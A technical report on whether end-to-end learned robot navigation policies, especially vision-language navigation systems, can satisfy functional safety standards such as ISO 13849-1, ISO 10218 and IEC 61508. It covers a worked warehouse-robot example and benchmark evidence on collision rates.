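# Can End-to-End Learned Robot Controllers Meet Functional Safety Requirements?

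## What must a robot prove before its safety functions are certified?

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system and protective devices working correctly. For example, a light curtain stops a robot when someone reaches through a row of light beams, but only if a sensor, some logic and a power switch all work. A steel fence protects people even if all the electronics fail, so it is not a matter of functional safety. International standards specify how reliable functional safety systems must be and what evidence their makers must produce.

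An end-to-end learned controller is a neural network trained to turn sensor data directly into motion commands or waypoints. It replaces the separate programs that a conventional robot uses to recognise objects, build a map, plan a route and steer, each of which engineers can specify and test alone. Vision-language navigation (VLN) policies are learned controllers that use camera images to follow instructions in ordinary language, such as "go to the loading bay and wait by the door". Nobody writes down the rules by which an end-to-end controller chooses a path, so it is hard to produce the evidence that functional safety standards require. Whether a maker can solve this problem depends on exactly what the standards require and which parts of the robot they cover.

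### From hazard to required level

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy robot in motion. Risk combines the severity of the possible harm with the probability that it occurs. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, take from the standards a basic requirement on every control system that faces a hazard: its maker must demonstrate that the risk has come down to an acceptable level. They write that level as a product of four factors:

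A = R × P(E|H) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

R is the rate at which the machine behaves hazardously, such as by driving towards a person. P(E|H) is the probability that this behaviour leads to a critical event, P(C|E) is the probability that nothing brings the event under control, and P(S|C) is the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm. If a new navigation program drives towards people ten times as often as the old one, R rises tenfold, and the risk stays the same only if some other factor falls by as much.

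A safety function is a specified action that keeps risk acceptable, usually by changing P(C|E). An example is stopping the robot when a person enters a zone. If the function fails, the risk can increase immediately. The condition it brings about is called the safe state, which is usually a standstill. The *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, lists the three stop categories in use: cutting the power at once, braking under control and then cutting the power, or braking and holding position with the power on.

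Two scales express how reliable a safety function must be. Performance levels (PL) run from a to e, and safety integrity levels (SIL) run from 1 to 4. Both depend partly on the PFH, the safety function's average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act, so a fault that only stops the robot unnecessarily does not count toward the PFH. The table below gives the PFH limits for each level, taken from the chart in Venus Automation's *Safety Guidelines* (2024). Its last column converts them into years of continuous operation.

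| Performance level | PFH (dangerous failures per hour) | Corresponding SIL | One dangerous failure every |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Machinery standards do not use SIL 4. The intervals between dangerous failures look long for one machine but less so for a fleet. A thousand robots running round the clock accumulate 8.76 million hours a year, so a failure rate just under the PL d ceiling would mean almost nine dangerous failures in that time. Most of these would hurt nobody, because a person would have to be in the robot's way before a test or inspection revealed the fault.

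A risk assessment determines the required performance level (PL). ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems in machinery, provides a decision tree for this called the risk graph. The designer decides whether the likely injury is slight or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard seldom or often, and whether they could usually get out of the way. A slight injury, rare exposure and a good chance of escape lead to PL a. A serious injury requires at least PL c, rising to PL d if exposure is frequent or escape is unlikely, and to PL e if both are true.

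Reliable parts alone are not enough to meet the upper performance levels (PLs). ISO 13849-1 caps the mean time to dangerous failure that a designer can claim for a single channel (one chain from sensor to switch) at 100 years. That is 876,000 hours, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is just inside PL c. A single channel without tests therefore cannot reach PL d. To reach it, the designer has to add built-in tests, a second channel, or both. The standard measures the effect of the tests as diagnostic coverage, the share of the dangerous failure rate that they detect. It sorts the possible structures into Categories B, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

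### Why software has no failure rate

All of this arithmetic concerns random failures, which happen when hardware wears out or breaks, such as a relay contact welding shut or a transistor failing. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but manufacturers can observe thousands of identical parts under similar loads and publish a failure rate.

Systematic failures come from errors in specification, design or software, and they recur under the same conditions. If a programmer enters a braking distance in feet into code that uses metres, the robot will stop in the wrong place every time that line runs, even though no part has worn out. So will every other robot with the same program, including any with a second processor that runs a copy of it. How often such an error appears depends on how often the conditions that trigger it occur, and therefore on the warehouse as well as the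 code. A software failure rate measured under one pattern of use holds only for that pattern, so the PFH calculation contains no term for software.

The standards control software by regulating how people develop it. *Functional Safety*, from In Compliance Magazine, lists coding practices, error checking, documentation, version control, and verification and validation at each stage. The software review produces documents showing that the developers followed the process. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook for the German accident insurers, treats software safety and measures against systematic failure as conditions for attaining a performance level, alongside component reliability and diagnostic coverage, so a very low PFH cannot make up for software written without a specification.

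A learned controller that mistakes a glass door for an open passage has failed systematically, because the same image would produce the same mistake again. The mistake may not count as a fault in the usual sense, since the processor computed the trained network's output correctly. Hess and colleagues point out that the classical standards define functional safety in terms of faults. Car makers have another standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when a system works as built but its abilities are insufficient.

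### The standards that apply to robots

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, and many other standards adapt it to a particular industry. IEC 62061 adapts it to machinery and uses safety integrity levels (SILs). ISO 13849-1 has a similar scope but uses performance levels, and designers can normally choose either standard. Type-C standards cover particular kinds of machine. Where a type-C standard differs from a general one, it takes precedence for machines built to it.

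For industrial robots, the type-C standard is ISO 10218. Part 1 applies to the robot itself and Part 2 to the complete application, including the gripper, workpieces and guards. ISO published new editions of both in February 2025, but many web pages and product documents still quote the rule from the 2011 editions. Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022) correctly states the rule then in force, which required the robot's safety-related control system to reach either PL d with Category 3, a two-channel structure in which no single fault disables the safety function, or SIL 2 with a hardware fault tolerance of one.

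The 2025 edition of Part 1 replaces this blanket rule with a level for each safety function. Nelson Shea (2022), in *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011*, listed the levels in the final draft of Part 1 that the committee had submitted for ballot. Some of them are:

| Safety function | Level in the draft of Part 1 |
|---|---|
| Protective stop (triggered by a protective device) | PL d |
| Monitoring of reduced speed | PL d |
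| Monitored standstill | PL d |
| Speed and separation monitoring (keeping a distance from people) | PL d |
| Emergency stop (triggered by hand) | PL c |
| Start and restart interlocks | PL b |
| Normal stop | PL a |
| Reset | PL a |

The emergency stop is the most surprising entry, since the old rule required PL d with Category 3. The published standard kept the lower level, at least in Part 2. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, last amended in September 2026, gives the defaults as PL c or SIL 1 for the emergency stop and PL d or SIL 2 for the protective stop.

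Category 3 is no longer compulsory, even at PL d. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) explain in *New standards for industrial robots* that a maker may instead show a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 258 years. This limit is less than half the normal PL d ceiling. The option allows Category 2, which has one working channel and a separate device that tests it, though Nelson Shea expected the limit to be hard to meet with a single-channel design. A robot belongs to Class I and needs only PL b or SIL 1 if, without any limiting function, its arm has a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a top speed of at most 250 mm/s and a force of at most 50 N.

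A robot maker working to Part 1 must use the levels in its Annex C, according to KAN's article on the final drafts, *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*. An integrator working to Part 2 can use the default level or justify another through a detailed risk assessment.

The old rule will remain in use for a while, sometimes deliberately. The new editions became harmonised standards in the European Union only on 7 September 2026, so a machine built to them is now legally presumed to meet the safety requirements they cover. As of May 2026, Universal Robots still held certificates to the 2011 edition and planned certification to the new one for January 2027. Every safety function on its robots has PL d with Category 3, which is more than the new edition requires for several of those functions.

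These levels do not determine what a driving robot needs. CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European edition of Part 1, excludes the mobility of robots fixed to driverless trucks or mobile platforms, as well as service robots in places open to the public. Driving in a warehouse or factory falls under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks. ISO's *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification* (2023) expressly covers automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots. It sets performance levels for the truck's own safety functions, and Pilz's *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023) lists person detection and the braking system among them. A mobile robot with an arm must therefore satisfy ISO 3691-4 for the base and ISO 10218 for the arm.

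### What a certificate covers

"Certified" can describe several things. A component certificate covers a single product, such as a laser scanner, used within the limits in its manual. A safety function certificate covers the whole chain from the detecting sensor to the switch that removes power. A machine certificate covers a finished product in its intended use, and a process certificate covers how a company develops its products.

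Universal Robots has most of these kinds of documents. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certifies its robot arms to ISO 10218-1 and their safety functions to ISO 13849-1. In December 2025 it also certified the company's process for developing secure software, under a cybersecurity standard. But an arm without a gripper is legally only partly completed machinery. Even when the arm is certified, the integrator, who adds the tool and installs the robot, has to assess the risks of the complete application, including those of a tool such as a knife. The integrator also has to put the CE mark on the complete application, by which a maker declares that a product meets EU law.

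Either an independent body or the manufacturer's own staff may review the safety file. *In Compliance Magazine* describes the same sequence of steps for both routes, but after an internal review the company declares conformity itself. The file contains the risk assessment, circuit diagrams, reliability calculations, test plans and results, and the source code of any safety software. A reviewer should be able to trace each hazard from the risk assessment to the test showing that the protection against it works.

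### A warehouse robot from start to finish

In this example, a robot carries shelves through a warehouse where people also walk. It weighs 600 kg loaded and drives at up to 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. It has a safety laser scanner at the front, a safety controller, and two wheel drives with a certified stopping function. A separate computer runs the navigation software. All figures in the example are assumed, but the method comes from ISO 13849-1.

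The main hazard is that the robot runs into someone or crushes them against a rack, which could cause serious and permanent injury. Exposure is frequent because people share the aisles with the robot for the whole shift. In a wide aisle they can usually see the robot coming and step aside. On the risk graph, these answers lead to PL d. If the aisle were too narrow for escape, the graph would lead to PL e. The maker of a driverless truck also has to meet the level that ISO 3691-4 sets for detecting people, so the risk graph is mainly useful for explaining the reasoning.

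The safety function needs a precise specification. In this case, the robot must stop before touching an object that enters the scanner's protective field. This field is an area of floor whose outline is stored in the scanner. Its length depends on how far the robot travels before it stops. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s, the scanner, controller and drives together take 0.3 seconds to react, and the brakes then slow the robot by 1.5 m/s every second. The robot travels 0.45 m before braking and 0.75 m while braking, so the field must reach at least 1.2 m ahead, plus allowances for measurement error and worn brakes.

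The designer next chooses the channel structure, here Category 3. The scanner reports an intrusion over two separate lines. Two processors in the safety controller read both lines and compare their results. Each drive has two independent ways to cut power to the wheel's motor. After a single fault in any of these parts, the other channel can still stop the robot.

The budget for the probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) comes last. A dangerous failure of the scanner, the controller or either drive disables the safety function, so the function's PFH is the sum of the PFH values of all four components.

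| Part of the safety function | Assumed PFH (per hour) |
|---|---|
| Laser scanner | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Safety controller | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Left wheel drive | 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Right wheel drive | 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total falls within the PL d band and uses one third of the allowance. For a real robot, the designer would take the figures from the component makers' data sheets. To claim PL d, every part must also meet that level's requirements on systematic failures. A part with a lower PL limits the whole function. Ferraro and colleagues work through a case in which a robot's own stop reaches only PL b and the gripper's stop reaches PL c. Without PFH values for the two parts, the designer can claim no more than PL b for the combined function.

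This budget does not include the navigation software. Under ISO 13849-1, the safety-related part of a control system starts where the safety-related signals arise, here in the scanner, and ends at the output of the elements that switch the power, here in the drives. The navigation computer sends speed commands to the same drives but does not control whether they receive power. An engineer could replace the navigation software with a program that issues random commands, and the robot would still stop for an object in the protective field. The certifier therefore does not need to examine the navigation software for this function, whether it is a conventional planner or a neural network.

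Designers have to build in this separation, and it is easy to lose. The 1.2 m field is long enough at 1.5 m/s, but at 2 m/s the same robot needs 1.93 m to stop. A navigation program that drove too fast would defeat the protection without changing the safety function itself. The robot therefore needs another safety function that measures wheel speed and stops the drives above the limit. The contents list in ISO's final draft of the truck standard includes a clause on overspeed detection. The same problem arises when a robot switches between a long field for open aisles and a short one for docking. If the navigation software makes that choice unchecked, it becomes part of the safety function and must meet all of PL d's software requirements.

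The budget also does not cover anything the scanner cannot detect. A typical safety scanner sweeps a single horizontal plane close to the floor, so it detects a person's legs but not a tabletop at chest height or the edge of an open loading dock. If the navigation software steers the robot toward either, this safety function will not stop it, so the maker needs another protective measure for those hazards.

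## How do vision-language navigation policies drive a robot, and how often do they hit things?

A robot depends on its navigation software to avoid anything outside the safety scanner's plane. In a robot with a vision-language navigation (VLN) policy, that software is a neural network that repeatedly chooses the next small movement or point to drive to.

### One control cycle

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MemVLN*, describe a typical policy, which they ran on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. At its core is a vision-language model, a network that another developer had already trained on images and text. One cycle runs as follows:

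1. The camera takes a colour picture, and the robot sends it over Wi-Fi to a workstation.
2. An image encoder converts this picture and up to 15 earlier ones into 2,700 tokens, the units of input that a language model processes.
3. A memory module adds 300 tokens that summarise the route so far.
4. The language model processes these tokens together with the instruction and writes out one action: move forward by 25, 50 or 75 cm, turn left or right by 15, 30 or 45 degrees, or stop.
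5. The workstation sends the action back to the robot, where a conventional feedback controller carries it out.

The network learns this behaviour by imitation. Its training data consist of routes through simulated buildings, with the correct action at every step. For each step, the training program calculates a loss:

loss = −log p(correct action)

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct action. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and 0.1 gives 2.30. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. The formula contains no term for the distance to a wall or a person, so the network learns to keep clear of obstacles only to the extent that the example routes do.

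Those routes often pass close to obstacles because most simulated datasets take them from shortest-path planners, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). The survey also describes a weakness in single-camera policies. An obstacle can drop out of view as the robot approaches it, and the policy may then steer into the space as if it were free.

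### Which parts are learned

Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, distinguish policies that choose the next movement directly from policies that choose among places to drive to. StreamVLN and NaVILA belong to the first group. StreamVLN outputs four movements at a time. NaVILA writes its movement commands in words, and a second neural network turns each command into leg motion, so both layers are learned. OmniNav outputs a single nearby waypoint with no alternatives, which Pham and colleagues' test software converted into turns and forward steps.

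ETPNav and ETP-R1 are topological planners. One learned network predicts nearby points that the robot could reach, and the planner adds them to a graph of places and the links between them. A second network scores the places against the instruction, and a conventional controller drives the robot to the chosen place. Engineers can specify and test the graph and the controller like any other program, but learned networks still determine the destination.

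Some recent policies control more of the robot's movement. *TANGO*, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built for the same G1 humanoid, outputs target angles for 29 joints, so the network also determines when the robot ducks, turns sideways or steps over something.

### How capable the policies are

Vision-language navigation policies are usually tested on R2R-CE, a set of 1,839 routes through scanned buildings that the policies did not see in training. RxR-CE is similar but has longer routes. The best results in late 2026 are well above those of a year earlier. *Navigent* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system reached the goal on 84.0% of R2R-CE routes and 86.0% of RxR-CE routes. In this system, a general-purpose multimodal model with no navigation training chooses the movements, and ordinary code interrupts when the measured movement differs from the commanded one, so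 it is not strictly an end-to-end learned controller.

Trained policies have also improved. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RepresentNav, which outputs eight waypoints at a time. It succeeded on 83.8% of routes in VLNVerse, another simulated test, about 20 percentage points more than the previous best. Other policies still score lower, and *PoseVLN* (2026) reports 64.6% on R2R-CE. In January 2026, the organisers of R2R-CE retired their test server, which held the hidden goals. Developers now compare policies on a public set of routes, and repeated tuning against those routes can inflate scores.

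Policies perform worse on real robots than in simulation. In their survey, Wang and colleagues ran JanusVLN, a policy that uses one forward-facing camera, on a wheeled robot in ten places, including laboratories, cafés and a garden. It succeeded in 22% of episodes, compared with 61% in simulation. CLASH, a system that chooses waypoints and has more sensors, succeeded in 51%. Its success rate fell to 37% when the robot also had to stop where the instruction said, for example outside a door rather than just inside it.

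### Why the usual scores ignore contact

Success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot stops within 3 m of the goal. Path efficiency usually means success weighted by path length (SPL):

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

N is the number of episodes. Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, lᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the distance driven. A robot that drives 12.5 m to a goal 10 m away scores 0.8 for that episode. Scraping along a wall doesn't lower either score, and cutting a corner too closely can even raise SPL by shortening the path.

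Pham and colleagues trace this omission to the field's history. In the first VLN benchmark, from 2018, the simulated robot jumped between fixed camera positions, so it could not hit anything. A 2020 version let it move in small steps through the same buildings, but researchers kept the old metrics. The simulator also understates the consequences of contact, because in its usual setting a robot that drives into a wall slides along it and continues.

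### The VLN-SAFE benchmark

In October 2026, Pham and colleagues published VLN-SAFE, a benchmark that adds contact recording to the standard tests. They ran six published policies on all 1,839 R2R-CE routes without retraining them. They then repeated the runs with sliding switched off, so a robot that stepped forward into an obstacle stayed where it was. All figures in the table are percentages. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

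| Policy | Success with sliding | Successes that include contact | Contact-free successes, as a share of all episodes | Success with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5 | 56.8 | 29.2 | 31.4 |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6 | 41.7 | 37.7 | 50.5 |
| ETPNav | 56.9 | 40.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| StreamVLN | 56.0 | 38.5 | 34.4 | 27.7 |
| CMA (2020) | 30.2 | 40.9 | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Seq2Seq (2020) | 22.1 | 41.5 | 12.9 | 10.4 |

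Between 38.5 and 56.8% of successful episodes included contact. OmniNav had the highest success rate, but three other policies completed more routes without touching anything. The newer policies reach the goal far more often than the 2020 ones, but their successful episodes include contact about as often, despite six years of progress in following instructions.

In a typical successful episode with contact, the first contact came 32 to 46% of the way through, rather than on arrival at the goal. ETP-R1 made contact on an average of five steps per such episode. On the longer RxR-CE routes, 79.1% of ETP-R1's successes included contact.

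Blocking lowered success by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. Under sliding, the robot got stuck at some point in 4.2 to 6.3% of episodes. Under blocking, this rose to 43.4–70.5%, because the policies kept commanding the same forward step into the same obstacle. Pham and colleagues checked papers with standard results, and only three state which setting they used.

In *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation*, a second team (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found much the same effect when they switched off sliding for three policies. StreamVLN fell from 57.1% to 30.3%, close to its result in VLN-SAFE. JanusVLN lost 33.2 points and DualVLN lost 13.8. Real robots do not behave exactly like either setting, since wheels slip and some contacts are easy to recover from. Blocking is the closer match for a robot whose protective devices stop it on contact.

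### What counts as contact

The simulator stores a map of the floor area where a cylinder the size of the robot fits. When a forward step would end outside this area, the simulator shortens or deflects the step. VLN-SAFE counts a contact whenever the robot travels less far than the policy commanded. On a 25 cm step, a shortfall of about 0.02 mm is enough, so even a slight graze counts.

This definition makes the contact rate a poor measure of injury. The simulator does not calculate force or damage, or record what the robot touched. Brushing a sofa and driving straight into a glass cabinet both count as contact. The simulated buildings contain no moving people, and turning on the spot never counts as contact. In the risk formula from the standards, the contact rate gives some indication of how often the machine behaves hazardously, but not of how severe the harm would be.

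Looser definitions can instead undercount contact. Some researchers infer contact from a robot's failure to move. When robots could slide along obstacles, that method missed 78 to 88% of the episodes with contact, because a sliding robot keeps moving. It would have found contact in 6.4% of ETP-R1's successful episodes instead of 41.7%.

He et al. retrained part of DualVLN with penalties for blocked steps, which cut the share of steps with contact from 34.0% to 12.7%. RepresentNav does well on a simpler task, driving to a given point without following spoken or written directions. In one indoor test, it arrived without a collision 97.5% of the time. When it had to follow one person among several using a single camera, its collision rate was 11.9%.

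### Contact on real robots

The tests on real robots are small, but several counted collisions. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, JanusVLN hit something in 51 of 100 episodes and CLASH in 7 of 100. CLASH used a panoramic camera and a LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances, to build a map. All its collisions happened in two of the ten places, where steps lay below the LiDAR's scanning plane. Because the two systems also differed in sensors and controllers, the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the policy.

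MemVLN collided in 14 of 30 trials (46.7%) on the humanoid robot. Li and colleagues found that TANGO averaged 0.40 collisions per trial on routes of about 10 m and 1.07 on routes of about 30 m, or roughly one collision every 25 to 28 m. InternVLA-N1, the policy they compared it with, collided about once every 7 to 9 m.

He et al. gave a four-legged robot running DualVLN 20 instructions in each of three settings, with nobody in its way. The robot reached the goal without contact in 80% of trials in a hallway, 55% in a bedroom and 30% between rooms. After retraining, these rates rose to 95%, 65% and 45%.

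A robot that moved at 0.5 m/s and hit something every 25 m would collide 72 times an hour, while the PL d ceiling is one dangerous failure per million hours. The two figures measure different things, and most bumps into furniture hurt nobody, but the gap is still far too large for such a policy to be a robot's only protection against collisions.

### What the policies rely on

If engineers knew which parts of an image determine a policy's movements, they could check whether those parts are the right ones. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Oliveira Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) investigated this for four policies: CorrectNav, DualVLN, AwareVLN and NaVILA. They blurred parts of the camera images and measured how far the planned movement changed. At 200 decision points, they also marked by hand the image regions a person would consider important for the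 next movement.

Of the most influential 1% of pixels, 66% lay inside the marked regions for CorrectNav and 48% for NaVILA. Including more pixels lowered the overlap. Much of what steers these policies is therefore scenery that a person would ignore, possibly because of accidental patterns in the training data. The marked regions showed what mattered for following the route, so the overlap does not measure whether a policy responds to obstacles.

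The results for language were similar. In tests that deleted groups of words from the instruction, the most influential word belonged to the relevant part in 34 to 51% of cases. For AwareVLN, no deletion changed the movement in 48% of the samples.

The policies also depend on earlier images. Blurring the oldest half of the stored images lowered success rates by 1 to 9 percentage points. Blurring 90% of them cut NaVILA's success rate from 50% to 14%, but CorrectNav's only from 56% to 36%. The researchers found no clear link between how strongly a policy reacted to a change and how often it succeeded. A certifier therefore cannot yet use such measurements to judge which policy is safer.

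### Properties that matter for certification

Four properties of these policies make them difficult to certify.

The first is the lack of a written specification. The nearest substitute is a collection of example routes. *From Language to Logic* (Sakano, Harrington and Xu, 2026) proposes a different kind of navigation system that includes a specification. People state rules, such as keeping 2 m away from trees or leaving grass within five seconds. Engineers translate the rules into formulas, and a program calculates by how much a planned path satisfies or breaks each one. The proposal is theoretical and assumes that the translation is correct, but it gives testers explicit rules to check a path against.

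The second is sensitivity to inputs unlike the training data. In simulation, Oliveira Makowski and colleagues replaced AwareVLN's usual camera with a fisheye camera mounted lower. AwareVLN can write out its reasoning before it acts, and with the new camera it did so in 3% of decisions, down from 12%. No component had failed, so a hardware test would not have detected the drop. Real cameras also add motion blur and lens flare, which are rare in simulated images.

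The third problem is run-time delay, which lengthens the stopping distance. MemVLN took an average of 0.69 seconds per decision on a fast graphics processor, and one decision in twenty took more than about 0.78 seconds. These times exclude taking the picture and sending it over Wi-Fi. At 1.5 m/s, the 600 kg warehouse robot would travel 1.04 m in 0.69 seconds and need 1.79 m in total to stop, not 1.2 m. TANGO's joint controller runs about 200 times a second, but the neural network plans new movements only every half second, so the faster controller does not speed up the robot's response to a new obstacle. Calculating a stopping distance also requires a guaranteed maximum delay, which a shared wireless network cannot easily provide.

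The fourth is frequent retraining. Wang and colleagues retrained MemVLN on 24 demonstrations from the real robot. Successes rose from 12 to 14 out of 30 trials. The number of trials with a collision stayed at 14, but their distribution across instructions changed. On one instruction they rose from one trial in five to four, and on another they fell from three in five to none. With so few trials, some of this may be chance, but behaviour can change even when the total does not. A system can also change while its network stays fixed. Zhou and colleagues use GPT-6 to rewrite Navigent's prompts and checking code after failures, and they score each revision by the number of routes it repairs minus the number it breaks. A revision that repairs five routes and breaks three scores +2, although a certifier would have to investigate all three new failures.

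## Do safety standards and law allow a neural network inside a safety function?

A neural network is part of a safety function if, for example, the robot relies on it to detect from a camera image that a person is close enough that the robot must stop. The general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, advises against using neural networks this way at the safety integrity levels most robot safety functions need, but does not forbid it. Newer guidance describes conditions under which some networks could qualify. A network that only detects people has a much better chance of meeting those conditions than a vision-language navigation (VLN) policy.

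### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, rates development techniques at each safety integrity level (SIL). The software architecture table in the 2010 edition includes "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, the standard makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A protective stop at PL d corresponds to SIL 2, so the "not recommended" rating applies to it.

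A developer may still use a technique marked "not recommended" but must record the reasons during safety planning and agree on them with the assessor. The row also covers less than many summaries suggest, because it applies to fault correction, in which software detects a fault in the system and works out a remedy. That is a different task from finding people in camera images.

Many people read the row more broadly. Analog Devices leaves out the words "fault correction" and applies the ratings to AI in general. Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024) report in *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* that the 2010 standard is usually taken to advise against AI methods even for diagnostics. One of them works for TÜV Nord, a German testing company, so an assessor would probably tell a robot maker something similar.

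Part 7 of the standard is more favorable to AI. Analog Devices quotes its statement that AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system". Diverse channels are redundant channels with different designs, so that one design error is less likely to disable both. Neither passage deals with a trained network that serves as a sensor or drives a robot.

A third edition of IEC 61508 is almost finished. The catalogue entry for the new Part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2026), records that the final vote closed on 13 November 2026 and still lists the document as in development. The main changes include a "clarification" of how the standard's scope treats AI.

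An earlier draft shows what this could mean. BSI, the British standards body, put the draft of Part 1 out for comment in 2025. The draft sorts software into three technology classes:

- Class I software falls under IEC 61508 in the ordinary way.
- Class II software falls under it only in combination with extra requirements from another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440.
- For class III software, makers can apply SILs to the hardware that runs it, but the standard does not cover the software itself.

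If the final text keeps this wording, the standard will for the first time define a way for some trained networks to be used in a safety function. It is less clear what will happen to the "fault correction" row, which the committee was reviewing in 2024 but IEC does not mention among the main changes to Part 3. Until the new edition comes out, assessors will keep using the 2010 table.

### Usage levels and technology classes

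The three classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an identical national edition. A technical report contains information and examples rather than requirements, so a product cannot be certified to it.

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. A network can carry out a safety function itself, it can control equipment that a conventional safety function protects, or it can help engineers develop a safety function. The report divides these uses into six usage levels. The robot examples in the table are illustrations.

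| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on a warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automatic decisions | A network that triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A network that looks for signs of brake wear and alerts a technician |
| B1 | Development tool for a function that can decide automatically | A language model that writes code for the protective stop |
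| B2 | Development tool for a function that cannot decide automatically | A language model that writes code for the brake-wear display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A route planner that changes how often the robot has to stop for people |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A program on a separate computer that reads shelf labels |

The technology class indicates how well developers can show that the AI has the properties safety requires. The AI belongs to class I if they can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. It belongs to class II if those standards are not sufficient but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. It belongs to class III if they can do neither.

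The level and the class together determine what a developer can do:

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| Level D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The table also assumes that all learning takes place during development, except at level D, where a system may continue to learn while it operates.

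One product can contain elements of several classes. A neural network runs on software libraries that multiply large tables of numbers. These libraries belong to class I because engineers can specify and test them like any other code. The trained model is more likely to be class II or III. A simple formula whose parameters an engineer sets by hand can be class I, even if somebody markets it as AI.

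### Which software requirements still work

An annex to TR 5469 assesses whether each technique in IEC 61508-3 works for AI, and finds that most do. Developers can use error-detecting codes and version control, guarantee a maximum cycle time, run black-box tests and repeat the tests after every change.

The difficulties are mainly with the model itself. The annex uses the example of a safety goal to detect all pedestrians on a road. To turn this into a software specification, engineers would have to define every form a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair. The equivalent specification for a laser scanner is short because it concerns objects of a given size and reflectivity at a given distance.

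Code coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run, is also less informative for a neural network. In a conventional program, much of the behaviour depends on branches, such as "if the distance is below 1.2 m, stop", and a test suite that takes every branch in both directions has exercised every decision. Neural networks typically have no such branches. A single image can run every line of the code, yet a correct result on that image is almost no evidence of how the network will handle the next one.

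TR 5469 does not treat these gaps as fatal. One of its worked examples is a mobile robot that carries materials around a warehouse, much like the 600 kg robot described earlier, except that a network replaces the laser scanner. The protective stop works as follows:

1. Cameras around the robot take pictures.
2. A neural network estimates the distance to the surface visible at each pixel and produces a depth image.
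3. Conventional software converts the depth image into a three-dimensional view.
4. Conventional software checks whether anything in that view violates the safety limits.
5. If so, it sends a stop signal to the motor.

The network is at level A1 because its output determines whether the robot stops. TR 5469 places it in class II. Its developers would have to specify the training images and relate them to the warehouse, measure errors per pixel, per image and per sequence, and map the results to the existing standards for safety sensors. They would also have to decide in advance how much testing would be enough.

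The example is encouraging for makers of learned sensors, but it is a plan for collecting evidence and contains no test results. It also benefits from a well-defined task, since a depth image has a correct answer that engineers can check with a measuring instrument. The navigation software has no comparable answer. It sits in a separate part of the robot, and the example assumes that it cannot interfere with the stop.

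### Where a VLN policy fits

If a maker relies on the VLN policy alone to avoid people, the policy is at level A1. Its class depends on whether developers can state what a safe output is and show that the policy produces it. The policies tested so far have no written specification, and many of their successful runs include contact with obstacles. On this evidence a VLN policy belongs to class III, for which TR 5469 offers no method at level A1.

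A developer could write a rule for the policy, for example that it must never command a step ending within 30 cm of an obstacle. This would give testers something to check, which is a step towards class II, but checking it requires an independent measurement of where the obstacles are. Once the robot has a sensor that can measure this reliably enough, a short conventional program can enforce the rule directly, and the maker no longer needs to certify the policy.

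In the other role, the policy drives and a conventional safety function stops the robot when necessary. The policy is then at level C or D, and a class III system is acceptable only at D. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate, which is how often the safety function has to act. A VLN policy raises that rate whenever it steers the robot towards someone. A strict assessor could therefore assign the policy to level C, which would leave the maker without a recognised method.

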